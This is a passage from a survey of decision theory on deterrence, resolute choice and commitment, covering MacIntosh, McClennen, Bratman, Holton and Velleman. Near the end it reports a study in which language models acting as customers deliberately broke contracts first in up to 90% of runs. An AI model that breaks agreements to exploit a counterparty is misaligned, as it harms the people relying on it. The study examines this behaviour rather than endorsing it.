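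Gauthier describes his theory as only a beginning. He wanted a person to do as well as possible by her own aim if she successfully acts on her reasons. He also wanted her reasons to reflect both how an act serves that aim when she performs it and the commitments that help her achieve it. These two demands conflict because what she can reasonably expect changes over time, so he thinks no account can align her reasons with her aim at all times.

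## Revising preferences so that the dispositions agree

Gauthier tried to align a person's reasons with her aim and, like most of his critics, assumed that the aim stays the same. Duncan MacIntosh lets it change. He keeps the standard theory, on which a rational agent maximizes expected utility by the preferences she has when she acts, but he applies it to preferences as well as acts. If an agent would best serve her present preferences by having different ones, MacIntosh thinks she should replace them. A defender that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate should therefore first come to prefer retaliation. Both the intention and the act will then be rational by the standard theory.

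### A defender that wants to retaliate

Suppose the defender comes to value an attack followed by retaliation at 50 instead of 0, and changes nothing else.

| | By the original preferences | By the revised preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, defender holds back | 40 | 40 |
| Attack, defender strikes back | 0 | 50 |
| Expected utility of being ready to retaliate | 90 | 95 |
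| Expected utility of open restraint | 64 | 64 |

Before the change, the defender can judge only by its original preferences. Under those, being ready to retaliate is worth 90 and open restraint is worth 64, so it should revise them. If an attack comes anyway, striking back is worth 50 under the revised preferences and holding back is worth 40, so the defender strikes back. It maximizes both times. The two dispositions also stop conflicting, because the restraining disposition applies only when striking back would just add to one's losses, and this defender now gains 10 by striking back.

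Any value above 40 would make retaliation preferable. A value above 100 would be dangerous, because the defender would then rather be attacked than left in peace, and might provoke an attack.

Some readers of an early version of the theory worried that agents who could choose their preferences would choose ones that are easy to satisfy. The defender, for example, might value retaliation at a million and think itself better off. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, answers that utility is only a measure of what agents prefer and how strongly, not a commodity they try to accumulate. The original preferences can justify a change only if it makes the outcomes they favour more likely, and by their measure the change is worth 90, however much the defender comes to value retaliation. His general rule is that a set of preferences *P* is rational if and only if no other set *P\** would, if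 the agent had it, better advance the satisfaction of *P*, a test that the defender's original preferences fail.

The new preference needs something like the earlier exception for fanatics, so MacIntosh has the defender prefer retaliation only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate could have influenced. An attack does not show that the attacker was beyond influence, because deterring someone only means making them less likely to attack.

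In the disarmament example, valuing peace above exploiting the other, say at 110 instead of 70, does not guarantee that the neighbours will disarm. If they choose in secret, and one thinks the other will disarm with probability *p*, disarming is worth 110*p* to her and keeping her weapons is worth 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*). She should disarm only if *p* is above three-quarters, and she has little reason to be so confident, because her neighbour is in the same position. MacIntosh therefore proposes that each come to value the act of cooperating with anyone who has suitably similar preferences. His agents still prefer to exploit people who would cooperate with anyone, since their original preferences give them no reason to forgo that gain.

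According to the theory, a defender that still has its original preferences when the attack comes should hold back, because changing them now would lose it 40 points by those same preferences. Its mistake was failing to change them earlier. By contrast, Fisher and the supporters of updateless decision theory would say that such a defender should retaliate even if it had never prepared to.

### Why the defender does not change back

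The defender acquired its new preference only to prevent an attack, but MacIntosh argues that it need not drop the preference once this has failed, because the reason for acquiring a preference can differ from what the preference is for. Someone who wants good grades only to get into graduate school has no reason to care about them after giving up on graduate school. But the defender now prefers retaliation for its own sake, whether or not retaliation is useful. If it dropped this preference, it would not retaliate, and by its revised preferences it would lose 10 points.

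A defender that has changed its preferences should change them again only if doing so would serve the new ones. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who worries about the defender's character. The paternalist will not let the defender retaliate, but will retaliate on its behalf if the defender first becomes a pacifist. The defender should then become a pacifist, because this is now the way to get the retaliation it wants.

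Lewis had objected that someone who acts on a specially acquired desire may satisfy that desire without serving her desires as a whole. MacIntosh answers that the defender must revise its whole preference ranking, rather than add a wish for revenge to an unchanged aversion to harm. It still prefers less harm to more in general, but it ranks retaliation above restraint after an attack by someone it could have deterred. This meets Lewis's objection but requires a much larger change to the defender's preferences.

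The act is still a bad choice by the defender's original preferences, since by that measure the defender ends up with 0 when it could have had 40. MacIntosh does not deny this. The defender gambled to serve those preferences and lost. But it no longer has them, so MacIntosh thinks they give it no reason to hold back.

### The case against Gauthier's two theories

MacIntosh claims that his theory delivers the benefits Gauthier wanted and that Gauthier's own theories cannot deliver them. He calls the difficulty for Gauthier's theories the reversion problem. A defender that has been attacked can form a new intention to hold back, just as it can make a new plan, and forming that intention now maximizes utility. Gauthier's 1984 theory, which judges an act by the intention behind it, therefore recommends restraint, as the standard theory does.

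Gauthier's 1994 theory was meant to secure at least assurances, but MacIntosh argues that it fails there too. Once the neighbour has helped with the farmer's harvest, the farmer can form a new intention not to help in return. Acting on it gets her 85 instead of 70, and she is still better off than if she had made no commitment. The neighbour foresees this and so does not help.

In correspondence, Gauthier replied that someone whose commitments lapsed like this would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees but thinks no way of deliberating can avoid the problem while the farmer's aim stays fixed. If that aim justifies her way of deliberating, a different way will serve it better once the neighbour has helped. He considers several readings of Gauthier, including one on which a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best overall, but the disposition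 that is best from now on still changes once the other person has acted.

This argument is stronger against the earlier theory. Under the later one, a farmer who has gained from her assurance should choose the best act compatible with it, and this requirement rules out the new intention. MacIntosh can ask why she should keep using this test when she would now do better without it. Gauthier can reject the reversion argument's assumption that a justified way of deliberating needs a new justification at every step.

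MacIntosh also denies that Gauthier can accept assurances while rejecting threats. The farmer gives up 15 points by honouring her assurance, and the defender gives up 40 by carrying out its threat. If it is mysterious how a rational agent could choose the worse of two acts, it is mysterious in both cases. The farmer is at least still better off than if she had promised nothing. But a defender that refuses to make threats accepts 64 when it could have expected 90, and its only consolation is that it will never have to bring about its own worst outcome. MacIntosh admits that intuitions conflict here, so he looks for a test that does not rely on them.

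MacIntosh asks whether an agent could always follow the theory. Suppose the defender could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. A theory that requires whatever act best serves the defender's aims requires this arrangement. If the theory also forbids intentions to act against those aims, it seems to forbid the arrangement too, because the brainwashing would produce such an intention. A theory that can always be followed has to drop one of these instructions. Keeping the ban on such intentions rules out both assurances and threats, while dropping it allows both. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's own standard favours allowing both, since a person who can make assurances and threats can expect her life to go better. He also accepts that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and concludes that the agent's preferences have to change.

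Parfit would not find a contradiction here. He thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational, as the man does in Schelling's Case, so the defender may still be right to bring about an irrational intention in himself. MacIntosh's argument works only against a theory on which the defender should avoid acquiring irrational intentions, whatever their benefits. People who assess acts and intentions separately need not accept such a theory.

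### Whether an intention could be enough

A less drastic possibility is that the intention itself provides a reason to act, so the defender can keep its preferences. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, begins by observing that rational agents seem able to adopt intentions that make acts rational, even acts they would otherwise have reason not to do. In an example he takes from Howard Sobel, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil.

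We can easily imagine forming this intention and then acting on it, since handing over a pencil is almost no loss, but the defender loses 40 points by retaliating. MacIntosh considers whether an intention might bind the defender as a promise to itself would. He replies that such a promise gives a reason only to someone who cares about keeping promises, and the defender cares only about its losses. If the defender came to care about keeping its promises, its preferences would have changed, which is what MacIntosh recommends.

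### Whether preferences can change for such reasons

A defender might change its preferences by taking a pill, undergoing hypnosis or spending time with different people. But MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent would not need any of these. Her preferences would change as soon as she saw that the change would serve them, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence.

The comparison with belief also suggests an objection. If it is irrational to believe something for money, as MacIntosh agrees, why is it rational to want something because wanting it is beneficial? He answers that evidence sets a standard for beliefs, but basic preferences have no similar standard. Here he follows Hume, who held that the object of a basic preference cannot make it irrational.

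Kavka, who refereed one of MacIntosh's papers, asked why it should matter to us whether any of our preferences is satisfied if each is justified only by its usefulness to an earlier one. MacIntosh replies that to have a basic preference for something just is for that thing to matter to you. People may be born with their first preferences, which need no justification. Only later changes need to be justified, and the earlier preferences justify them.

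This reply explains how an acquired preference could matter to someone, but not how she could acquire it on demand. A woman offered a million dollars to want to drink Kavka's toxin can immediately see the advantage of wanting to and still find the toxin repellent. MacIntosh has to call her irrational to that extent, and by the same standard nearly everyone is probably irrational.

His most persuasive example is moral education. Small children have selfish aims and cannot hide them. Their parents withhold approval and trust until they see that the children have come to care about fairness for its own sake. So people may well acquire basic preferences because having them is advantageous. But in this example the change takes years of pressure from others, so a defender expecting an attack would more likely need the pill.

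Someone who thinks that pointless retaliation is objectively bad will call the change bad faith, a wilful blindness to the harm. MacIntosh answers that an outcome can be bad without giving a particular agent a reason to avoid it. Retaliating still does just as much harm, but a defender that has justifiably stopped caring about that harm in this case no longer has a reason to avoid it. This answer depends on his argument that the opposite view leads to the contradiction about brainwashing.

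### Which preferences measure success

The retaliating defender has failed by its original preferences but has made the best of a bad situation by its revised ones. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, examines this difference with a story about marbles. A man wants as many of another person's marbles as he can get. The owner, tired of guarding them, offers him five if he will come to want exactly five. He should clearly accept. The owner then changes the offer to five marbles if the man will come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks he should accept this too, because he currently prefers five marbles to none, even though he will end up with five things he detests.

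Critics objected that a rational person should also consider the preferences she expects to have. MacIntosh replies that rationality requires her to bring about what she now prefers, whether or not she will still prefer it when it happens. For example, people who buy life insurance want their families to be secure after they die, when they will no longer want anything. He adds that someone who now prefers films to a house but will later prefer the house cannot choose by both rankings at once.

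An agent who has revised her preferences could give some weight to both the old ranking and the new one. If the defender weighted its original and revised preferences equally after an attack, retaliating would be worth 25, the average of 0 and 50, and holding back would be worth 40. It should then hold back unless the revised value of retaliation were above 80. MacIntosh doubts that we can compare the strength of a person's preferences at different times, and he gives past preferences no authority. But then he too uses timing to settle the conflict, since the defender should retaliate only because its latest preferences count and its earlier ones don't.

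Revising preferences also raises the question of whose success we are measuring. MacIntosh imagines that Christ, who wants to minimize harm, can prevent an attack only by acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. He thinks Christ would survive this change if he made it by reflecting rationally on his original values, but not if someone wiped his brain and reconditioned it against his will. A defender that chose to take a pill would fall somewhere between these cases.

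An editor at the journal *Ethics* instead took the proposal as a reason to doubt that fulfilling a person's desires is enough to make her life go well. If it were enough, someone who has to carry out a retaliatory threat would count as doing well merely because she has come to want to. MacIntosh answers that no fixed standard of a good life could coherently guide an agent in every case of this kind, but this answer again relies on the contradiction about brainwashing. Without that argument, the editor can maintain that the defender's change from 0 to 50 alters only its attitude to the outcome, which is as bad for it as before.

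## Deciding at the time of action: backward induction, plans and resolve

A defender that keeps its original preferences still has to decide what to do after an attack. Many of the proposals so far are dispositional accounts, on which an act is rational because of the disposition it expresses. On a deliberative account, an act is rational because sound deliberation at the time would select it. The simplest deliberative account is the standard theory, on which the defender should compare 0 with 40 and hold back. On other deliberative accounts, an earlier plan affects the comparison, or the agent should not make the comparison again.

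The two kinds of account can overlap. Crossley (1996), in *Toxic dispositions in strategic rational choice*, interprets Gauthier's dispositions as structures of plans and argues that an act done to further a plan is rational if the plan maximizes utility. Retaliation carries out the defender's plan, but it is unclear what it would further, since the plan's purpose was to prevent an attack that has now happened.

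### Three ways of solving a decision tree

A decision tree sets out an agent's choices, and the events between them, in the order in which they happen. Suppose the defender must first decide whether to build missiles, which cost 5 points and without which it cannot strike back. The tree then looks like this:

- Build the missiles
  - No attack: 95
  - Attack
    - Strike back: −5
    - Hold back: 35
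- Do not build them
  - No attack: 100
  - Attack: 40

The attacker predicts what the defender will do. As before, the chance of attack is 0.1 if the defender would strike back and 0.6 if it would not.

A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will later want to carry it out. The naive defender builds the missiles and plans to use them, but after an attack it sees that holding back is better and changes its mind. The attacker expects this, so the missiles have no deterrent effect, and the defender's expected utility is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 35 = 59.

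Sophisticated choice means planning only what one predicts one will later want to carry out. The sophisticated defender knows it would never use the missiles, so it saves the 5 points and can expect 64.

Resolute choice means adopting the best plan and carrying it out even when departing from it later would have a better outcome. The resolute defender builds the missiles and uses them if attacked, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−5) = 85.

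The naive defender does worst only because the attacker can predict its change of mind. If the attacker could see only the defender's present plan, the naive defender would get 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 35 = 89, more than either of the others. It would benefit from the unforeseeable change of mind described earlier.

In most problems these three ways of choosing lead a maximizer of expected utility to the same acts. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains this by two properties. An agent is dynamically consistent if she finds it best at every point to continue with her original plan. Her choices are separable if what she chooses in one part of a tree does not depend on the rest of it. Someone who maximizes expected utility normally has both properties, because the value of her whole plan is an average of what she can expect in each situation, weighted by its probability.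 Leaving the missiles aside, the defender's expected utility is

100 × (1 − *a*) + *v* × *a*

where *a* is the chance of attack and *v* is what the defender gets after one. If *a* is fixed, raising *v* from 0 to 40 always improves the plan, so the best plan includes the best act after an attack. But the attacker responds to the plan. When the defender raises *v* to 40 by planning to hold back, *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the total falls from 90 to 64.

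The defender's best plan therefore fails a popular test of dynamic consistency that Schwarz discusses. The test requires that if a plan is choosable at the start, continuing it is choosable at any later point. The plan to retaliate is best at the start, but a defender that compares its options after an attack would not choose to continue with it.

### Why game theorists call the threat empty

Game theorists solve such problems by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what the person making it would choose, and then move to the decision before it, taking the later choice as given. Sophisticated choice applies the same method to one person's successive decisions.

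Applying backward induction to deterrence also requires the attacker's utilities. Suppose staying away is worth 0 to the attacker, an unanswered strike is worth 10, and a strike followed by retaliation is worth −50. After an attack, the defender would get 0 from retaliating and 40 from holding back, so it holds back. The attacker foresees this and expects 10 from striking and 0 from staying away, so it attacks.

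The game has another Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In this one, the defender would retaliate if attacked, and the attacker stays away. The attacker would lose 50 by striking. The defender would gain nothing by changing its strategy, because it gets 100 as long as nobody attacks.

Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, thought that some equilibria of this kind depend on threats that nobody would carry out. He required the players' strategies to be in equilibrium in every subgame, a condition called subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at some later point and could be played as a game of its own. The subgame after an attack contains only the defender's choice between 0 and 40, and retaliating is the worse option. The equilibrium with the threat is therefore not subgame perfect, and game theorists say that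 the threat is not credible.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley 2011) adapts Selten's idea to a single agent. If she would choose ice cream when facing only the last part of the tree, her plan for the whole tree should also have her choose ice cream there. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a way of choosing to have this property, subtree perfectness, in every tree. The resolute defender strikes back only because of an earlier part of the tree, so resolute choice lacks this property.

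In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour use this point against Gauthier's 1984 argument that a rational nation could deter attackers without binding itself in advance. They answer that threats that are not credible invite attack, so his calculation makes sense only if something guarantees that the defender will carry out its threat.

Subgame perfection assumes that each player will do whatever is best for them when the time comes, so it does not prove Gauthier wrong about rationality. But it does describe the difficulty faced by a defender whose enemies make this assumption. Even a resolute defender has to convince them that it is resolute.

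### Commitment devices

A defender can escape the difficulty with a commitment device, which is anything it does beforehand to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Political scientists have studied one called an audience cost, in which a government publicly stakes its reputation on a threat so that it will suffer at home or abroad if it backs down.

Suppose an audience cost takes *c* points from the defender if it holds back after an attack. Holding back is then worth 40 − *c*, and retaliating is still worth 0. If *c* is above 40, the defender will want to retaliate. The attacker can work this out, so the chance of attack is 0.1 and the defender's expected payoff is 90. If *c* is only 30, the defender will still hold back, and the attacker knows it. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, less than the 64 it would be with no audience cost.

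Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, analyse a more complicated case, in which the attacker does not know how much the defender values what it is defending. They find that large audience costs can be very effective, and that a defender whose threat succeeds never incurs them. But some attackers cannot be deterred, and large audience costs can then make a defender fight a war when it would otherwise have conceded. In the running example, an audience cost above 40 reduces the chance of attack from 0.6 to 0.1, but every remaining attack leads to retaliation, whereas under open restraint none would. Sawada and colleagues also note that there is less evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to commit a government.

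They therefore propose that a government commit itself, by law or through an automated system, to a rule for signalling, while staying free to fight or back down. Before it knows how strongly it will feel about a future crisis, it decides which visible and costly measures, such as a military alert, it will take at each level of resolve. Because the rule fixes what each measure means, the measures need not cost much. A government that will probably be resolved can even take the costly measure only when it is not, so that doing nothing signals resolve. Sawada and colleagues find that when a government cannot create large audience costs, this design gives it a higher payoff than audience costs do and makes war less likely.

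Such a rule helps a government that may turn out to be willing to fight. It would not help the defender in the running example, which always prefers 40 to 0, because the attacker would only learn of that preference from an accurate signal. This defender needs a device that changes its later choice and is hard to undo. Suppose a law required retaliation, but parliament could repeal it at a loss of 20 points to the defender. After an attack, the defender would repeal the law and keep 20 rather than retaliate and get 0.

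A device that works changes the defender's decision tree so that, after an attack, retaliating is either the best act or the only one available. The defender can then maximize its utility both before and after the attack. This solves its practical problem but leaves open which of the two acts is rational for a defender without a device.

### McClennen's case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can often do without such devices. Devices take money and effort. If using one took 10 points from the defender, the defender could expect 80, while a defender that could be resolute without one would get 90. A sophisticated chooser also has to give up good plans whenever she predicts she will abandon them.

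Jaffray gives an example in which a sophisticated chooser does worse whatever happens. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser dislikes bets with unknown odds. Someone will toss a coin before she bets on the colour of a ball, and she plans to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. Before the toss, this plan has a known one-in-three chance of winning, because she is equally likely to bet on either colour. But after heads, a bet on black would have unknown odds, so she would prefer to bet on red. Because she foresees this, she accepts an alternative at the start that pays slightly less than her plan, whichever way the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn.

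A resolute chooser keeps to the original plan and is better off in every case. The argument for resolve is weaker for a defender. A resolute defender does better on average than a sophisticated one, but if an attack comes, it gets 0 when it could have had 40.

People can also benefit from resolve when nobody is predicting them. In a model from *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a person looks for a prize among several boxes and tries to limit how much she could regret her choice. If she could commit, she would decide at the outset whether to search, and once she had opened one box she would keep going until she found the prize or ran out of boxes. But her later selves may stop early, which makes starting less worthwhile.

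McClennen describes an agent's resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". He thinks that, as with cooperation between people, the later self has reason to cooperate when both selves do better under the arrangement than without it. The farmer who promised to return her neighbour's help meets this condition, but a defender that has been attacked does not, because retaliating leaves it with less than it would have had without the arrangement.

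On this reading, McClennen's argument leads to much the same conclusions as Gauthier's 1994 test, and supports keeping promises better than carrying out failed threats. A defender could reply that the arrangement was good for the agent's future selves on average, since most of them would live in peace. That would justify retaliation only if the one self who is attacked should accept a loss for the sake of others who will now never exist.

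Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate. He suggests that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. However, two people can cooperate because each can respond to what the other does, whereas the earlier self has finished acting and cannot respond to the later one. If the later farmer keeps the 15 points, she cannot lose the help she has already received.

Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, states the objection more generally. If a person would abandon an intention if she reconsidered it, it is hard to see how the intention could make it rational for her to act, since what is rational for her when she acts seems to depend on how things look to her then. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) add that strong resolution leaves too little room for agency at the time of action, and compare the resolute person to a machine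 locked into its plan.

McClennen's supporters can answer that a resolute person still considers the later decision and counts her having adopted a plan as relevant to it. But they still have to explain why having adopted the plan is relevant for someone who cares only about outcomes, when all the outcomes she can still affect count against carrying it out.

### Bratman's no-regret condition

Michael Bratman looks for a position between sophistication and resolution. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) starts by observing that people often make partial plans in advance, fill them in later, and use them to coordinate their own actions over time and with other people. They could not coordinate this way if they dropped their plans whenever their preferences wavered.

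In a response to Bratman, Alberts says that the sophisticated planner accepts two principles. Under the linking principle, a rational person who plans to do something in certain circumstances should not suppose that she will fail to do it if they arise. Under the standard view, whether it is rational to act depends on how she ranks her options at the time. Together, these principles prevent the defender from planning to retaliate. They also prevent someone from planning to stop after one glass of wine if she knows she will want a second when the bottle is on the table, although that plan seems perfectly sensible.

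Under a condition Bratman adds, the drinker should keep to her resolution if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret it if she had not. She will probably be glad in the morning that she stopped, so it is rational for her to stop even though she now prefers to continue.

A defender that retaliated would not be glad afterwards, because it would have 0 instead of 40, and a defender that held back would have nothing to regret. So the condition gives it no reason to retaliate. A farmer who cares only about her harvest would not be glad to have returned the help either, because she would end up with 70 instead of 85. The condition supports keeping the promise only if she would have some other reason to regret breaking her word, as most people would.

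Unlike McClennen, Bratman does not compare having the plan with never having had it. The islander whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life can be very glad he had it and still wish, when he is about to die, that he had handed over the coconut.

The condition depends on the preferences the agent has at the end. If the defender revised its preferences as MacIntosh recommends, it would be glad to have retaliated and would regret having held back, so it would meet both parts of the condition. Bratman needs to explain why the agent's feelings at the end should count for more than what the agent wants when acting. Hinchman (2017) notes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman later based the condition on a broader account of when an attitude has the authority to speak for the agent.

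*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and proposes to rebuild the condition around trust in oneself. In Hinchman's version, the relevant regret is about having trusted the intention at all. After a useless counterattack, a defender might well wonder how it could have trusted its earlier plan.

### Holton on when not to reconsider

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks we should first ask whether to reopen a decision. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), he treats a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. A weak-willed person is too ready to abandon her resolutions. So it can be rational for someone to act on a resolution without reconsidering it, even if she would rationally have changed her mind had she reconsidered.

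Holton thinks it is reasonable to tend not to reopen a resolution in response to the temptation it was meant to overcome. He also thinks it is reasonable to tend to reopen it if the reasons for forming it no longer hold, or if circumstances turn out to be importantly different from what one expected.

These guidelines work well for the drinker, whose reasons for stopping are just as good when the bottle is in front of her. They conflict for the defender. It knew when it resolved to retaliate that it would want to hold back after an attack, so under the first guideline it should not reconsider. But it made the resolution to prevent an attack, and that reason no longer applies. The farmer is in a similar position, since she expected to be tempted by the 15 points but made her promise to get help that she now has.

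The drinker's judgement is also likely to be worse in the evening than in the morning, which is a good reason to trust the earlier decision. But the defender may be judging clearly when it decides whether to retaliate. If the attack does distort the defender's judgement, anger might make it too willing to retaliate, as Kroon suggested, and it would then do better to reconsider.

Hinchman criticizes both Holton and Bratman, and gives a larger role to narrative. On this account, someone who commits herself to a course of action expects that, when the time comes, she will be swept along by a story about herself in which that act comes next. This may describe how a government with a long history of standing firm could come to retaliate. But the same government might also see itself as a protector of its people, and the next act in that story would be to avoid adding to their losses.

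### Velleman on deciding how to decide

Gauthier held that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well our lives go if we use them. David Velleman questions this in "Deciding How to Decide", an essay in his collection *The Possibility of Practical Reason*. We already need some way of deliberating to choose one for its usefulness. Kagan's dilemma raised a similar problem for choosing a theory of rationality by its benefits.

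In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman derives the standard from what it is to act at all. He argues that action has a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such. Similarly, an attitude that did not aim at truth would not be a belief. Gauthier denied that acts have such a standard independent of how we reason about them.

The implication for the defender depends on what the aim is. Velleman connects it with being in conscious control of what one does and understanding it. If that is right, an agent has some reason to carry out her decisions, because she could not settle now what she will do later if her decisions lapsed as soon as they became inconvenient. This reason would apply to the defender's threat as well as to the farmer's promise. But someone who abandons a plan because she sees it has become pointless is also in control of what she does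 and understands it. The aim therefore seems to favour keeping commitments without requiring it, and the 40 points still count against keeping this one.

| Account | After an attack | After the neighbour has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Hold back | Keep the 15 points |
| Resolute choice, as defined above | Retaliate | Return the help |
| McClennen, if both selves must gain | Hold back | Return the help |
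| Bratman | Hold back | Keep the 15 points, unless breaking her word would bring regret |
| Holton | Depends on which guideline prevails | Depends on which guideline prevails |
| Velleman | Some reason to retaliate, not clearly decisive | Some reason to return the help, not clearly decisive |

### Contracts between resolute agents

Recent work has asked what resolute agents would agree to. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove a result about a game with two stages. One player first decides whether to accept a contract that the two have already negotiated. If she accepts, she performs her part, and the other player then either complies or exploits her. A resolute second player will comply under three assumptions:

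1. Both players prefer mutual compliance to having no contract.
2. The first player would rather have no contract than be exploited.
3. The first player knows which plan the second has adopted before deciding whether to accept.

If the second player plans to comply, the first will accept, and both will benefit. If he plans to exploit her, she will see this and refuse. Complying is therefore his best plan, and because he is resolute, he carries it out even though he could then gain by breaking the contract. The argument applies to the farmer, as second player, if helping her for nothing would leave her neighbour with less than the 50 he gets by harvesting alone.

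The result can fail if the exploitation is mild. Suppose the farmer could return most of the help but leave early, so that she gets 75 and her neighbour gets 60. He would get only 50 by harvesting alone, so he accepts even though he knows what she is planning. Leaving early is now her best plan, and her resolve only ensures that she carries it out. He could prevent this by being resolute himself and refusing anything less than full help, but he would have to be willing to accept 50 instead of 60.

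Sajja and Zimmermann extend the result to a game in which the first player can also break the contract. The second player's best plan is then to comply if she complies and stop if she does not, provided that this makes cheating unprofitable for her. The plan is weak against a breach near the end. If a customer withholds the last payment after the last delivery, the supplier has nothing left to withhold in return. A supplier who foresaw this would refuse the contract only if losing the payment made it worse than no contract, so neither safeguard prevents small, late breaches.

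Repeated dealings can sometimes deter cheating. If the two farmers exchanged help every year without end, could always detect a breach, and would never cooperate again after one, full compliance would be better for anyone who valued the next harvest at least 3/7 as much as the present one. That fraction is the 15 points gained by cheating divided by the 35-point difference between 85 and 50. Repetition does not help a farmer who is about to move to Florida.

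The theorem assumes a resolute agent and identifies the plan she should adopt. It gives no reason to be resolute to someone who has already received the benefit and doubts that her plan still matters. It also doesn't directly cover the defender, because an attacker does not agree to be deterred. The conditional plan includes a kind of punishment, as when a supplier stops delivering to a customer who has stopped paying, but this usually saves the supplier money. Retaliation only adds to the defender's losses, so the defender would need resolve to punish as well as to cooperate.

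Sajja and Zimmermann also had language models carry out contracts in a simulated catering business. When the models played customers, and the supplier would comply as long as they did, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 27% of runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44% and GPT 5.6 Sol in 90%. Most of these breaches appeared deliberate. But the models were prompted to maximize their own utility, and the contract was already in force, so the supplier could not refuse to deal with a model that was likely to cheat. The models faced the farmer's decision after he has received help, but not the earlier stage, when being resolute would help him get it.

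Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, study agents that choose a target and then stop recalculating. They cite McClennen among those who suspect that constant calculation can itself prevent cooperation. In their simulation, each hunter can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1 or join others to catch a stag, which is worth 5 to each if exactly the required number take part. When a stag required five or six hunters, the group's payoff rose with the number of hunters committed to stags. When it required only two, committed hunters reduced the group's payoff, because the others could manage without such rigidity. When it required seven or more, a few committed hunters made no difference.

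A hunter who waits by a stag is better off for having waited if enough others come. Her resolve protects her from doubts about them, and carrying out the plan is not against her interests in the end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent always does better by defecting, Huang and colleagues find that the calculating agents exploit the committed ones. The farmer and the defender are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that other people can see their plans before acting.

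### When to reopen the decision

A deliberative account covers only what the defender should conclude when it deliberates, so dispositions can still conflict over whether to deliberate again after an attack. Suppose the defender plans to retaliate and could follow either of two rules. Under the first, it reopens a plan only when something unexpected happens. It always knew that an attack was possible, so it keeps its plan and retaliates. Under the second, it reopens a plan whenever carrying it out would be very harmful, so it reconsiders and holds back.

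If the attacker can tell which rule the defender follows, the first rule is better before an attack and the second is better after it, by the same figures as for the two original dispositions. A tendency to leave one's plans alone is itself a disposition, so the same conflict arises over which tendency to follow.

Some reasons for not reconsidering a plan are independent of this conflict. Deliberation takes time, and people who are tired or frightened often do it badly. But the defender needs only a moment to see that 40 is more than 0, so these reasons would justify retaliating only if reconsidering were likely to lose the defender more than 40 points.

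Bratman accepts that the general benefits of stable intentions can sometimes justify following one in a particular case, but he restricts this to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship. Rule-worship is following a useful rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman attributes the unrestricted view to McClennen. On a restricted view, the defender can rely on a habit of not reconsidering and so not ask whether to retaliate. But once it has noticed that it could save 40 points, it has already reopened the question and can no longer rely on the habit to settle it.

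Bratman conjectures that the unrestricted view may be more suitable for someone designing an artificial planner with limited resources. A designer chooses the planner's habits in advance and never has to make the later decision. A government could try to put itself in the designer's position by forbidding its officers to review their orders after an attack. If the officers could not get around the prohibition, it would be another commitment device, and the government would again have changed the decision tree.
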